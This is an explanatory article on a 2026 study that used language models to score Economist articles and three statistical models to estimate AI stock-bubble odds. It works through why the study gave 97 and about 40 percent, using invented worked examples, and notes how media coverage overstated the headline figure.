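# Why one study put the odds of an AI stock bubble at both 97 percent and about 40 percent

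## The study and its three readings for September 2026

A financial bubble is a period when buyers push the price of an asset far above its worth. Famous cases include British railway shares in the 1840s, internet shares in the late 1990s and American housing before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors have since put enormous sums into chipmakers, data centres and the companies that develop artificial intelligence, and economists have been debating whether AI shares are in a bubble too.

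In November 2026, the economists Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge posted a paper on SSRN, a website where researchers share work before a journal has accepted it. They used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to score bubble warnings in about 170 years of articles from The Economist, and then fed the scores into three statistical models. Each model estimates a bubble probability, the chance that a bubble is under way in a given month. For September 2026, one model gave 97 percent and the other two gave about 40 percent.

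The paper was public by 18 November, when Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, pointed to an article about it by Toby Nangle of the Financial Times. London Business School published its own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), on 25 November.

The 97 percent comes from a dynamic factor model, which explains several data series by one or a few hidden common factors that change over time. Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a short item from the Chinese-language service of a Russian state news outlet, reports this and adds that the same model gave 92 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000. It describes all three September readings as high by historical standards, and 97 percent as the most pessimistic of them and not a scholarly consensus. Sputnik's reporting is second-hand, but its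 September figures match those in Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI and reviewed by a human editor.

Much less is public about the other two models. Sputnik and Techkoll both describe them only as "alternative" models and round their results to about 40 percent, so it is unclear how closely those results agree. Two of the three models gave the lower figure, but that doesn't show it is right, because models that share most of their design will share most of their mistakes.

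### What a bubble probability is

The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) defines a bubble as a market price far above an asset's intrinsic value, which is what the asset's future income is worth today. It also notes that people can struggle to tell whether a bubble is under way. Anyone can look up the price, but the intrinsic value depends on income that nobody has received yet.

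A textbook formula shows how much room that leaves. Suppose a share will pay its owner an amount D next year, the payment then grows at a yearly rate g for ever, and investors demand a yearly return of r. The share is worth

V = D / (r − g)

Suppose an invented company has D = $2 and r = 8 percent. If the payment grows by 3 percent a year, the share is worth 2 / 0.05 = $40. If it grows by 6 percent, the share is worth 2 / 0.02 = $100. A market price of $100 is therefore two and a half times intrinsic value under the first forecast and equal to it under the second. The range of defensible forecasts is probably much wider for AI companies, because their eventual revenue is in dispute.

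William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler count a large boom as a bubble only if it ends in a crash that reverses the earlier gains (Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?* reproduces the abstract of their working paper). The definition is clear, but nobody can apply it to September 2026 until a crash has either happened or failed to happen. A boom alone isn't enough to identify a bubble, because they also found in US data from 1792 to 2024 that booms do not reliably predict crashes.

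Grotteria and his co-authors compared the wording of financial journalism with its wording during 22 past bubbles in ten countries, rather than comparing AI companies' share prices with their profits. A high bubble probability means, roughly, that journalists' warnings that month resembled those from earlier bubbles.

Turning wording into a percentage takes a statistical model, a set of equations that here uses the article scores to estimate something researchers cannot observe directly, whether a bubble is under way. The researchers have to decide which inputs to use, how much weight each one gets, how far last month's state carries over into this month, how to scale the result and which formula turns it into a probability. Economists call these choices together a specification. Two models with different specifications can produce different probabilities from identical article scores. This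 is at least part of what happened here, because the three models gave different weights to the scores, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. The chance for September was therefore 97 percent if the dynamic factor model describes bubbles correctly, and about 40 percent if one of the alternatives does.

Whether 40 percent is high depends on the base rate, which is how often bubbles have occurred in the historical record. A 40 percent chance of rain, for example, is high for a desert. Techkoll, citing the Swedish financial channel EFN, reports that the two lower readings are far above the historical average. They are therefore also warnings, though weaker than the 97 percent reading.

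### A bubble, a crash and the size of a fall

Much of the coverage conflates three different quantities. The 97 and 40 percent figures are both estimates of the first, the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September. They don't predict when a bubble might end. Techkoll reports that the researchers distinguish between identifying a bubble and predicting when it will burst, and years can pass between its identification and its collapse. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in share prices in December 1996, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index kept rising until March 2000.

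The study also has figures for a separate quantity, the chance of a crash within six months. In the passage Roush quotes, Nangle writes that the articles imply a probability of about 20 percent on average, and never below 12 percent in 170 years. Sputnik gives the actual frequency of such crashes as 5.7 percent, so on average the articles overstated the danger by a factor of about three and a half. The 20 percent is an average across the whole period, so it isn't a forecast for the winter of 2026 either.

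Some invented numbers show how far a bubble probability can lie from a crash probability. Suppose a crash follows within six months in 15 percent of bubble months and in 4 percent of ordinary months. If p is the bubble probability, then

P(crash within six months) = 0.15p + 0.04(1 − p)

With p = 0.97 the chance of a crash is 14.7 percent, and with p = 0.40 it is 8.4 percent. The two estimates differ by 57 percentage points on the bubble but by only about six on the crash. Someone who hears "97 percent" and pictures a near-certain collapse overestimates the chance of a crash by a factor of more than six. The true conditional rates could be higher or lower than those used here, but turning the headline figure into a crash forecast requires estimating them separately.

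A 97 percent probability of a bubble doesn't indicate how far prices would fall; the drop could be 20 percent or 80. Writers covering the study often mention the dot-com crash because the readings are similar. After that peak, the Nasdaq lost 77 percent and about $5 trillion of market value disappeared, according to Вильтовский in *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху*. The study's closest finding on the size of a fall, as Techkoll describes it, is that high index values have tended to precede lower Nasdaq returns over the following 12 to 24 months, but lower returns could mean anything from a weak year to a crash.

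### How the 97 percent figure travelled

The part of the Financial Times article that Roush quotes is about journalists and does not mention AI. In it, Nangle asks whether a long-term analysis would show financial writers to be collectively "a bunch of Chicken Littles" whom readers should ignore, and answers no.

A week later, the summary on London Business School's page included the line "we are 97% likely in an AI financial bubble" but left out the two readings of about 40 percent. The same sentence moved from the chance of a bubble to advising business leaders to prepare for a crash, and the title went further, with a warning to expect a "major market collapse". Whoever wrote those lines, the page names one of the paper's authors as co-writer, so it is hard to blame the simplification on careless reporters alone.

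Grotteria himself makes a more modest claim. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, he concedes that the press constantly raises false alarms, but says what matters is whether journalists are "warning louder than usual", which he thinks they now are. All three models are consistent with that claim. Similarly, the sentences Wilkins quotes from the paper describe current levels as ones that have historically accompanied bubbles, without giving a percentage.

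Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism on 1 December, reported only the 97 percent figure. He mentioned the three models but not that two of them put the odds below 50 percent. He also wrote that the index's probability before the dot-com crash was 94 percent. According to Techkoll, that number means that the index was higher during the dot-com bubble than in a normal month in 94 percent of comparisons. It would then measure how well the index ranks months, which is consistent with Sputnik giving a separate figure of 92 percent for the probability of a bubble in 2000. If Techkoll is right, as seems likely, Futurism gave its readers the wrong number to compare with 97 percent.

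Coverage in other languages made the figure sound more certain. Вильтовский, retelling Futurism, reports that an investment bubble had already formed by September and gives the probability as 97 percent. The Chinese finance site 中财网 wrote "as high as" 97 percent in *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), but it also left out the lower readings. The full headline of *Une étude estime à 97 % la probabilité que les actions liées*, on the French site Developpez.com, adds that the study points to a major crash. 24 Канал's Ukrainian headline, *Професійні вчені довели існування бульбашки штучного інтелекту науковим методом* (2026), says that scientists have proved the bubble exists, and the page's description adds that they predict when it will burst, although the researchers kept that question separate from their result.

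Some outlets also reported the lower estimates. The British technology publication Computing reported the 40 percent figures, and The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, credits Computing for them and states that none of the numbers measures the probability of an imminent crash. EFN, drawing on the American broadcaster CNBC, also gave both figures, and Techkoll got them from EFN. Even there, though, the headline gave only the 97 percent figure, and the rest appeared in the text. A reader who read only the headlines would have learned the result of one of the three specifications.

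### The market in November

AI shares were already falling when the paper appeared. On 5 November the Nasdaq entered correction territory, by convention a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent high (Fitzgerald 2026, *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) called the day a wipeout for companies tied to the building of AI data centres. On 16 November, two days before Roush's note, the Nasdaq lost another 2.5 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia 4.12 percent (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings*). Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, writes that the stock-market listing of the AI developer Anthropic that week failed to reverse the slide, and quotes Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange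 Commission, as saying "It's already a bubble". People were therefore reading a September estimate during a November sell-off, and Wilkins's suggestion that the bubble may be bursting now rests as much on the sell-off as on the study. The falls do not prove the 97 percent estimate right, because shares can drop by 10 percent without any bubble. They do make it out of date, but it is hard to guess whether a November estimate would have been higher or lower, because lower prices narrow the gap between price and value, other things being equal, while a sell-off gives journalists more to be alarmed about.

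## How Economist articles become monthly scores

All three models start from the same monthly scores, which summarise what The Economist printed. To produce them, the researchers first separated articles about financial markets from the rest of the magazine. A language model then scored each financial article for several features, and the researchers combined the scores by month.

### The archive and the filter

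The archive holds about 796,000 articles. Techkoll and Sputnik both date them from 1843, when the magazine began, to 2013, an average of nearly 400 a month. According to Wilkins, around 468,000, or 59 percent, counted as "containing substantive discussions of financial markets". That leaves roughly 230 a month to score. From his account, the language model seems to have done this sorting too.

Routine reports on bond sales or grain prices contain little alarm, so the more of them the filter lets in, the lower a month's score. This would do little harm if every month had the same mix of articles, because all the scores would fall alike, but the magazine changed a good deal over 170 years. In 1845, during the railway boom, its founder James Wilson extended its name to The Economist, Weekly Commercial Times, Bankers' Gazette, and Railway Monitor. A weekly for bankers and railway shareholders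 has a different mix of articles from a modern magazine with pages on science and the arts, so the filter may have passed a much larger share of the articles in 1850 than in 2010. The 59 percent figure is an average over the whole archive, so it can't show whether that share changed.

### What the language model looks for

Wilkins calls the language model "specially-trained", but journalists often use "trained" for two different methods. Training in the technical sense adjusts a model's internal numbers using examples, such as a few thousand articles that people have already scored by hand. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and gives it written instructions along with each article. Wilkins and the other reporters don't name the model or quote its instructions, so it is unclear which method the researchers used.

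Prompting a general-purpose language model would be a reasonable way to score the articles. *When the crowd speaks*, a European Central Bank working paper by Wagner and Metzler, used one such model, ChatGPT 5.1, to sort more than eight million Reddit posts about investing. Its labels were more accurate than those of FinBERT, a model built for financial text, which missed irony and slang and labelled too many posts neutral. The Economist uses less slang than Reddit but probably at least as much irony, so FinBERT might misread some of its articles too.

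Reporters have named several of the features that the model scored:

- Wilkins lists the presence of specific financial indicators and the intensity of speculative narratives.
- 中财网 lists language about excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and euphoria among investors. These may be separate scores, or they may be parts of what Wilkins calls the speculative narrative.
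- The Financial Times passage that Roush quotes adds each article's implied crash probability, the six-month crash risk that its wording suggests.

Unlike a simple word count, a language model can take account of what a sentence means. A program that only counted uses of the word "bubble" would treat "There is a bubble in chip shares" and "There is no bubble in chip shares" alike.

Some of these features also indicate opposite moods. Euphoria is a sign that investors expect prices to keep rising, while a regulator's warning is a sign that somebody expects them to fall. Both are common in bubbles, so it makes sense to look for both, but they may peak at different times. Early in a boom, euphoria may be strong and warnings few, while after prices start to drop, warnings may be common and euphoria weak. An index that adds them up could therefore stay high well into a slump, after the bubble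 is over.

The implied crash probability is a percentage, but reporters don't give the scales for the other features. The model might have answered yes or no, or given a score from 0 to 10. A yes-or-no score would record that an article warned of a bubble but not how strongly. Bubble warnings appeared in every month of the 170 years, so any useful information must come from how many articles contain warnings or how strong those warnings are.

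Some evidence suggests that a language model can recover the mood of a market from old newspapers. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bybee (2023) used language models to generate 120 years of economic expectations from historical news. The results closely matched survey answers, including many of their departures from what a rational, fully informed forecaster would have expected. This is encouraging because a score for speculative narrative should reflect what writers believed at the time, including their mistakes. However, Bybee could check his results only where surveys existed, and there were none of British investors in railway shares in 1845. The model's training data may also include accounts of how each historical boom ended, which matters most when the researchers test the index on past bubbles.

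### From articles to a month

News reports on the study don't explain how the researchers combined the article scores. The simplest method is to take an average. Here is an invented month with three articles and two features:

| Invented article | Speculative narrative (0 to 10) | Implied crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial on spending on data centres | 8 | 35% |
| Report on bank profits | 2 | 12% |
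| Report on house prices | 5 | 25% |
| Average for the month | 5 | 24% |

It's impossible to tell from the averages alone whether 5 and 24 percent are high. They are also in different units, so adding them would make no sense. A common solution is to standardise each series, which means measuring how far the month lies from the usual level in terms of how much the series usually varies:

z = (this month's average − average of past months) / standard deviation of past months

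The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the monthly values spread around their average. Suppose that the narrative score has averaged 3 in the past, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the crash probability has averaged 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then

z(narrative) = (5 − 3) / 1 = 2

z(crash) = (24 − 20) / 4 = 1

Both features are above their usual level, and the speculative narrative is further above it. A statistical model can now combine them.

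In this example, the month's score also depends heavily on the filter. If the filter had let in two more articles, both routine market reports with a narrative score of 0, the month's average would have been 15 / 5 = 3 and its z-score would have been 0. The month would then have looked ordinary, even with the alarming editorial still included.

The researchers probably did standardise the scores in some way. Wilkins quotes them as writing that a bubble is much more likely when the intensity of reporting "rises well above its own history". But that history could cover different lengths of time. Wagner and Metzler compare each day on Reddit with the year before it, which suits an indicator of short-term moods but would work badly for a bubble index, because bubbles can last for years. If the narrative score in the example rose from 3 to about 5 and stayed there, after twelve months a one-year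 window would contain only scores of about 5. The z-score would then be close to zero, even though the magazine's writers were as alarmed as before.

Comparing a month with the whole archive avoids that problem but creates another. In *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025) built a monthly index of speculation from business and financial reporting in The Times and found four distinct epochs. If those four cover the whole period, they last nearly 60 years on average. If The Economist's coverage has similar long swings, a month from a speculative epoch would look alarming next to the full 170 years and unremarkable next to the ten years before it. The September 2026 scores could therefore be "well above" history when compared with the full archive, but only slightly above it when compared with the previous decade.

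### The years after 2013

The archive seems to end in 2013, long before the month that made the study famous. Sputnik reports that the researchers built the index from articles published between 1843 and 2013 and then carried it forward to September 2026. Sputnik's verb for that second step, the Chinese 推算, can mean either calculating or extrapolating. Techkoll gives the same dates for the archive, and they fit the usual description of the study as covering 170 years, since 1843 to 2026 would be 183. If the dates are right, none of the 796,000 articles is about the current AI boom, which started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

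There are 153 months between the end of 2013 and September 2026, and it's very unlikely that the researchers filled them by extrapolation alone. Statistical forecasts of a series like this one tend to drift back towards its long-run average when no new data arrive. Suppose that the index keeps 98 percent of its distance from the average from one month to the next, which would make it very persistent. After 153 months it would keep

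0.98^153 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent of that distance. Whatever mood the magazine was in at the end of 2013, a forecast from that point would have predicted an unremarkable September 2026. Grotteria's claim that the warnings are now unusually loud would also be hard to support without scoring recent articles.

So the researchers almost certainly added newer text, but news reports don't identify it. The obvious candidate is later text from The Economist itself, perhaps from its website. Even then, the new text could differ from the old. An archive of scanned pages may include every small notice and table, along with words the scanning software misread, while a website may leave out the notices and add newsletters and online-only commentary. Articles from a different publication could differ much more.

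A small difference of this kind can greatly change a month's z-score. In the invented month above, the narrative average was 5, two standard deviations above normal. Suppose the month's articles come from a new source that scores one point higher than the old archive for reasons unrelated to bubbles, perhaps because it has fewer dull notices. On the old scale the month would score 4 and its z-score would be 1 instead of 2, so the change of source would account for half of the original z-score.

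Researchers can correct for this if the two sources overlap. They score both for the same years, say 2010 to 2013, and subtract the average difference from the newer scores. Comparing the spread would also help, since one source's scores may vary more than the other's. Grotteria and his colleagues may well have done this, but the coverage doesn't mention it.

The correction is important because all three models use these scores. If the scores for 2026 are too high, the 97 percent reading and the two readings of about 40 percent are probably too high as well, and comparing the models won't reveal the problem. A calmer source could equally make all three readings too low. So although all three are high by historical standards, they are weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

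The comparison with the dot-com bubble depends on the same join. The dynamic factor model's 92 percent is for 2000, which the archive covers, but its 97 percent is for September 2026, which is outside the archive. One can conclude that September 2026 looked more like a bubble than the height of the dot-com boom only by assuming that scores from the older and newer articles are on the same scale.

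### Which market the articles are about

The filter selected articles about financial markets in general, not just AI shares. An article on Tokyo land prices in 1989 would count towards its month's score just as one on Wall Street would. The bubbles that the researchers use for comparison are also varied, including railway shares, internet shares, the housing boom before 2008 and the Savings and Loan crisis, a wave of failures among American mortgage lenders in the 1980s and early 1990s.

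In the sentences Wilkins quotes from the paper, the researchers say their method "warns of significant concerns about a financial bubble", without saying where the bubble is. Grotteria and Othen write of an "AI financial bubble" on London Business School's page. 中财网 is more specific still, giving the probability that AI-related shares are in a bubble.

The researchers have some basis for linking the score to AI. Techkoll reports that they point to the rapid rise of AI shares and heavy spending on data centres and computing infrastructure, and see a danger that speculative expectations are partly driving valuations. Any worries The Economist expressed about markets in September 2026 very likely included AI. But the link is still the researchers' interpretation, because the method, as reported, doesn't separate worries about AI from worries about house prices or government debt.

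An invented month shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that the magazine published 200 articles on financial markets, 60 of them about AI. The AI articles have an average narrative score of 7 and the rest an average of 3, which is the normal level. The month's average is

(60 × 7 + 140 × 3) / 200 = 4.2

All of the excess over 3 comes from AI. But the month's average would be the same if every article in the magazine had scored 4.2, whatever its subject. Only a breakdown by subject can tell these two months apart. Such a breakdown is feasible, since Wagner and Metzler had their language model label each Reddit post by topic as well as by mood, and they can produce a separate indicator for a single group of shares. A similar series for The Economist's AI articles would come much closer to measuring an AI bubble, although it couldn't go back to 1843.

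Without one, "AI bubble odds" is a loose name for the study's figures. If the models estimate the chance of a bubble somewhere in the financial markets, the chance that AI shares are in one is

P(AI bubble) = P(bubble) × P(AI shares are in it, given a bubble)

The probability of an AI bubble can equal the published figure only if AI shares are certain to be part of any bubble now under way. If that is 90 percent likely, the 97 percent becomes about 87 percent and the 40 percent becomes 36. This adjustment is small because AI is the most obvious candidate, and it does little to close the gap between the models. Applying the figures to another market, such as London flats, would require a much larger adjustment.

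It is also unclear which country's markets the index describes. The comparison with later Nasdaq returns connects it to American technology shares, but the Nasdaq has existed only since 1971, and for most of the archive's history The Economist was a British paper with mainly British readers. The index by Quinn and his colleagues is clearer, because it was designed to measure speculation in one country and draws on one newspaper published there. It overlaps with the Economist archive for 170 years, so researchers could use it to check how closely the magazine's alarms followed British markets. But it ends in 2019, too early to cover the AI boom.

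## How three models turned the same scores into 97 and about 40 percent

Each model needs at least two steps to turn the monthly scores into a bubble probability. It combines the scores into one signal, a number that rises when the magazine's language is more speculative or more alarmed than usual, then converts that signal into a percentage. The models could differ at either step.

Only Sputnik attributes the 97 percent to a dynamic factor model, but this is plausible because economists often use such models to extract one signal from several noisy series. The only reported cause of the gap is the different weights that Wilkins mentions. Any other explanation is an inference from how models of this kind usually work.

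### Inside a dynamic factor model

The classic use of a dynamic factor model is to track the business cycle. Employment, factory output, sales and incomes tend to rise and fall together, and the model attributes their shared movement to one hidden quantity, the state of the economy. In the bubble study, the observed series would be the article scores, and the hidden quantity would be something like the speculative mood in the financial press.

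The general form has two equations:

x_t = Λf_t + e_t

f_t = Φf_(t−1) + u_t

The subscript t stands for the month. The other symbols are:

- x_t, the list of scores for the month, one for each feature, which researchers normally standardise first.
- f_t, the hidden factor, or a short list of factors if one is not enough.
- Λ, the loadings, which measure how strongly each score responds to the factor. With a loading of 0.9, a score rises by 0.9 on average when the factor rises by 1.
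- e_t, the noise, which is the part of each score that the factor doesn't explain. A run of articles about one fraud trial might raise the score for regulators' warnings and nothing else.
- Φ, the persistence. With a single factor it is one number, and a value of 0.95 means that 95 percent of last month's factor carries over into this month.
- u_t, the shock, which is any change in the factor that last month's level did not predict.

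Researchers observe only x_t and must estimate the rest. The usual method, maximum likelihood, searches for the loadings, persistence and noise levels that make the observed scores most probable. A quicker method, principal components, finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation in them. Researchers then fit the second equation to that combination.

Under both methods, a score that moves closely with the others gets a large weight. Take three invented features with these loadings: 0.9 for the speculative narrative, 0.8 for the implied crash probability and 0.3 for regulators' warnings. If the scores and the factor all have a standard deviation of 1, the noise variance of each score is 1 minus the square of its loading, which gives 0.19, 0.36 and 0.91. The best estimate of the factor from one month's scores weights each score in proportion to its loading divided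 by its noise variance:

0.9 / 0.19 = 4.7

0.8 / 0.36 = 2.2

0.3 / 0.91 = 0.33

Dividing these by a common constant, 7.1, gives weights of 0.66, 0.31 and 0.05. The narrative score has about 14 times the weight of regulators' warnings because its loading is three times as large and it is much less noisy.

In the invented month from the earlier example, the narrative was two standard deviations above its usual level and the crash probability one. If regulators' warnings were at their usual level, the estimate is

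0.66 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 1.6

A plain average of the three scores would be 1.

That calculation uses one month alone. The second equation brings in the months before it, usually through the Kalman filter, a procedure that engineers also use to track aircraft from noisy radar readings. The filter predicts this month's factor from last month's estimate and then moves part of the way towards the value that the new scores suggest:

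estimate = prediction + K × (new reading − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when the scores are noisier. Say that Φ is 0.95, K is 0.4 and the new scores on their own point to a factor of 2. If last month's estimate was 1.5, the prediction is 1.425 and the new estimate is

1.425 + 0.4 × (2 − 1.425) ≈ 1.66

If last month's estimate was 0, the new estimate is only 0.8. The same articles produce a reading twice as high in the middle of a long period of alarm as at the start of one. Using last month's estimate makes sense because bubbles last many months, and it limits how much a single odd issue of the magazine can affect the index.

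A weakness of using the method for this purpose is that neither equation refers to bubbles. The factor is whatever the scores have in common, so if The Economist had adopted a livelier style that raised every score, the factor would have risen too.

Standard versions of the factor model also assume that the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the others. That assumption is doubtful when one language model produces all the scores. If the language model tends to give dramatic articles high marks for everything, its errors will be correlated, and the factor model will count them as signal.

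The September 2026 reading may also not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A factor estimate for early 2000 can use only the articles published up to then (a filtered estimate), or it can also use what the magazine printed in 2001, when people knew how the boom had ended (a smoothed estimate). For the last month in a dataset, the two are the same because there are no later articles. If the study used smoothed estimates for the earlier months, the dot-com reading of 92 percent reflects hindsight that was not available for the 97 percent reading.

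### From a factor to a percentage

A factor has no natural unit, because doubling every value of f_t and halving every loading gives a model that fits the scores exactly as well. Turning the factor into a probability of 97 percent therefore requires a further step, and the meaning of the number depends on that step. News reports on the study do not describe it.

One possibility is a logistic regression on dated bubbles. The researchers would mark each past month as a bubble month or an ordinary one, perhaps using their 22 bubble episodes, and then fit the curve

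p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the signal's distance from its usual level in standard deviations, a sets the probability when z is 0, and the slope b sets how quickly the probability rises with the signal. A reading of 97 percent would mean that, according to the fitted curve, 97 in 100 months with a signal that strong are bubble months.

The result then depends on who dated the bubbles and how. *A three-step machine learning approach to predict market bubbles with financial news* (2025) dates bubbles with a statistical test for explosive price growth, then tries to predict them from news sentiment and economic data. Prices can grow explosively without historians later calling the episode a bubble, so the same articles could get a different probability depending on whether the dates came from the test or from historians.

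A regime model needs no dates. It assumes that the world switches between two hidden states, each with its own typical scores, and estimates the chance of each state in a given month. The researchers would call one of the states "bubble", but the calculation only finds the split that best fits the data, which might be between loud and quiet periods at the magazine. The researchers would have to check separately whether the loud periods were bubbles.

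The percentage could also be a simple rescaling of the factor. A percentile, for example, is the share of months in which the factor was lower. There are about 2,200 months between 1843 and September 2026, so a percentile of 97 would mean that the factor was higher in roughly 66 of them. Another common rescaling uses the bell curve, which turns a factor 1.88 standard deviations above average into 97 percent.

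If the researchers rescaled the scores to percentiles, 97 percent is not a probability in the ordinary sense. A sound model should be calibrated, meaning that about 97 in 100 of the months it gives a 97 percent bubble probability turn out to be bubble months. Percentiles aren't calibrated, because 3 percent of months would be at or above the 97th percentile even in a country that had never had a bubble.

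News reports contain a few clues about which method the researchers used. Techkoll reports that readings of about 40 percent are far above the historical average. If so, the alternative models can't be producing percentiles, which average 50 by construction, and the bell curve is ruled out for the same reason. The case against a percentile is weaker for the dynamic factor model. If its 92 percent for 2000 were a percentile, the factor would have been higher than at the dot-com peak in about 175 months, or nearly 15 years in total. That seems like a lot, but a history with so many bubbles might just contain that many.

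Wilkins also quotes the paper as saying that the index "successfully identifies many historical bubble episodes". That would be a modest achievement if the researchers had fitted the curve to the dates of those episodes, so the phrase is slight evidence for a regime model or a rescaling, although researchers do sometimes describe a good fit this way.

Sputnik also reports that crashes followed every time the bubble index rose above 40 to 50 percent. The index evidently has its own percentage scale, but Sputnik doesn't specify which model the threshold belongs to or how soon the crashes came. The threshold may even apply to the implied crash probability, which Sputnik discusses just before. If it does apply to a bubble probability, the result is strange, because a calibrated reading of 45 percent should be a false alarm more than half the time. If a crash followed every such reading, the readings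 were too low, there were too few of them to judge, or the crashes came too long afterwards to prove much.

### The two alternative models

News reports do not give the names, formulas or exact readings of the other two models, which The Intellectualist calls only "alternative statistical methods". But researchers who build a complicated index usually compare it with simpler ones, so we can consider what simpler ones would do with the same scores.

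The simplest is an equal-weighted average:

s_t = (x_1t + x_2t + … + x_kt) / k

where k is the number of features. It requires no estimation, so nobody can tune it to produce a particular answer, but a noisy feature counts for as much as a reliable one.

A regression would instead choose weights according to how well each feature has predicted dated bubbles:

s_t = β_1x_1t + β_2x_2t + … + β_kx_kt

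This can produce very different weights from a factor model's. Regulators' warnings had a weight of only 0.05 in the invented factor model because they moved mostly independently of the other indicators. But if regulators rarely issued warnings outside bubbles, a regression might give their warnings the most weight. The drawback of a regression is that it can fit the peculiarities of a few past episodes.

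This table shows the invented month under all three designs, with made-up regression weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The combined signals don't all vary by the same amount, so the last column divides each by its own standard deviation, calculated from the loadings above.

| Design | Weights (narrative, crash probability, warnings) | Signal | Signal in its own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, one month only | 0.66, 0.31, 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
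| Equal-weighted average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Regression on dated bubbles | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The factor model gives the highest signal because the month's most unusual score happens to be the one it weights most heavily. The two simpler models give fairly similar signals. This resembles the pattern in the study, but different scores could easily have reversed it. If regulators' warnings had been the unusual feature, the regression would have given the highest signal.

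### One signal, both headlines

Even if the models agreed completely about how unusual September's articles were, the curve that converts the signal into a percentage is enough on its own to produce both 97 and about 40 percent.

Take the logistic curve with a = −2.4. When the signal is at its usual level, z is 0, the slope drops out of the formula, and every version of the curve gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.4)) ≈ 8 percent

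When the signal is two standard deviations above its usual level, a slope of 1 makes a + bz equal to −2.4 + 2 = −0.4, which gives a bubble probability of 40 percent. A slope of 2.94 makes it −2.4 + 5.88 = 3.48, which gives 97 percent. The articles, signal and starting point are the same in both cases, but each additional standard deviation counts as stronger evidence under the steeper slope, where it multiplies the odds of a bubble by 19 rather than 2.7.

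| Slope b | Bubble probability at z = 2 | Chance of no bubble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 93% | 7% |
| 2.94 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The quantity a + bz is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is a better scale than percentages for measuring how far apart the real readings are:

ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48

ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

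The gap is about 3.9 in log-odds. The dynamic factor model gives odds of 32 to 1 in favor of a bubble, while the alternatives give 2 to 3, so its odds are about 48 times as high. Going from 20 to 77 percent is also a rise of 57 percentage points, but it requires only a 13-fold increase in the odds. Rounding in the lower readings hardly matters, because the gap is still between 3.7 and 4.1 if "about 40 percent" covers everything from 35 to 45.

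When the estimated chance of a bubble is already near 100 percent, raising the slope adds few percentage points but greatly reduces the chance that there is no bubble. Raising it from 2.94 to 4 adds less than three points to the 97 percent figure, but cuts the chance of no bubble from 3 percent to 0.4 percent, a factor of eight. People find 97 percent impressive because it leaves so little doubt, and the amount of doubt it leaves depends heavily on the slope.

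The slope is also hard to estimate. Most months in the archive were presumably ordinary, so there is much less data on the top of the curve than on the bottom. If the estimated slope were 2.94 with a standard error of 0.7, its conventional 95 percent range would run from about 1.6 to 4.3, and the bubble probability at z = 2 could be anywhere from 68 to 99.8 percent. Averaging over that uncertainty gives about 94 percent. Using only the best-fitting curve would give odds of a bubble twice as high as the averaged result.

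With few episodes, a logistic regression can also produce extreme estimates. If every month above a certain signal level was a bubble month and every month below it was ordinary, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit and any month above that level gets a reading near 100 percent. This could plausibly happen with 22 bubbles, especially if only a handful of them produced strong signals. But it would require an unusually clean division, and by Techkoll's figure the index was higher in a bubble month than in an ordinary one 74 percent of the time, which indicates a good deal of overlap.

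That 74 percent doesn't show which slope is right, either. It measures only how well the index ranks bubble months above ordinary ones, and changing the slope doesn't change the ranking. A curve that gives 40 percent for September 2026 could therefore score the same on this test as one that gives 97 percent.

The slope also affects how much an error in the scores would change the result. Correcting for a change of source after 2013, as in the earlier example, would lower z from 2 to 1. The probability would then fall from 97 percent to 63 on the steep curve, and from 40 percent to 20 on the gentle one. Neither probability would fall by more than about half, but the odds would fall by a factor of 19 on the steep curve, compared with 2.7 on the gentle one.

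### What probably caused the gap

Wilkins reports different weights for the three models. To see how much the weights might explain, we can put the three invented signals of 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations through the same curve. With the steep slope, the results are about 94, 80 and 66 percent. With the gentle slope, they are about 35, 25 and 20 percent. The results span about 28 points in the first case and 15 in the second, well short of the roughly 57 points between 97 and 40 percent.

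The steeper the curve, the less the models' signals have to differ to produce 97 and about 40 percent. If every model used the gentle curve and the alternatives had a signal of 2 standard deviations, the dynamic factor model would need a signal of 5.9 to reach 97 percent. Weighting the same scores differently is very unlikely to produce a signal that large. With the steep curve, signals of 2 in the dynamic factor model and 0.7 in the alternatives would be enough, and different weights could well produce that difference. So weights can explain the whole gap only if all three curves are steep.

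If all three models weight the scores differently, as Wilkins implies, then changing the weights made little difference between the two alternatives. So the weights alone probably don't explain why the dynamic factor model's result is so different. That model more likely has some other feature that the alternatives lack.

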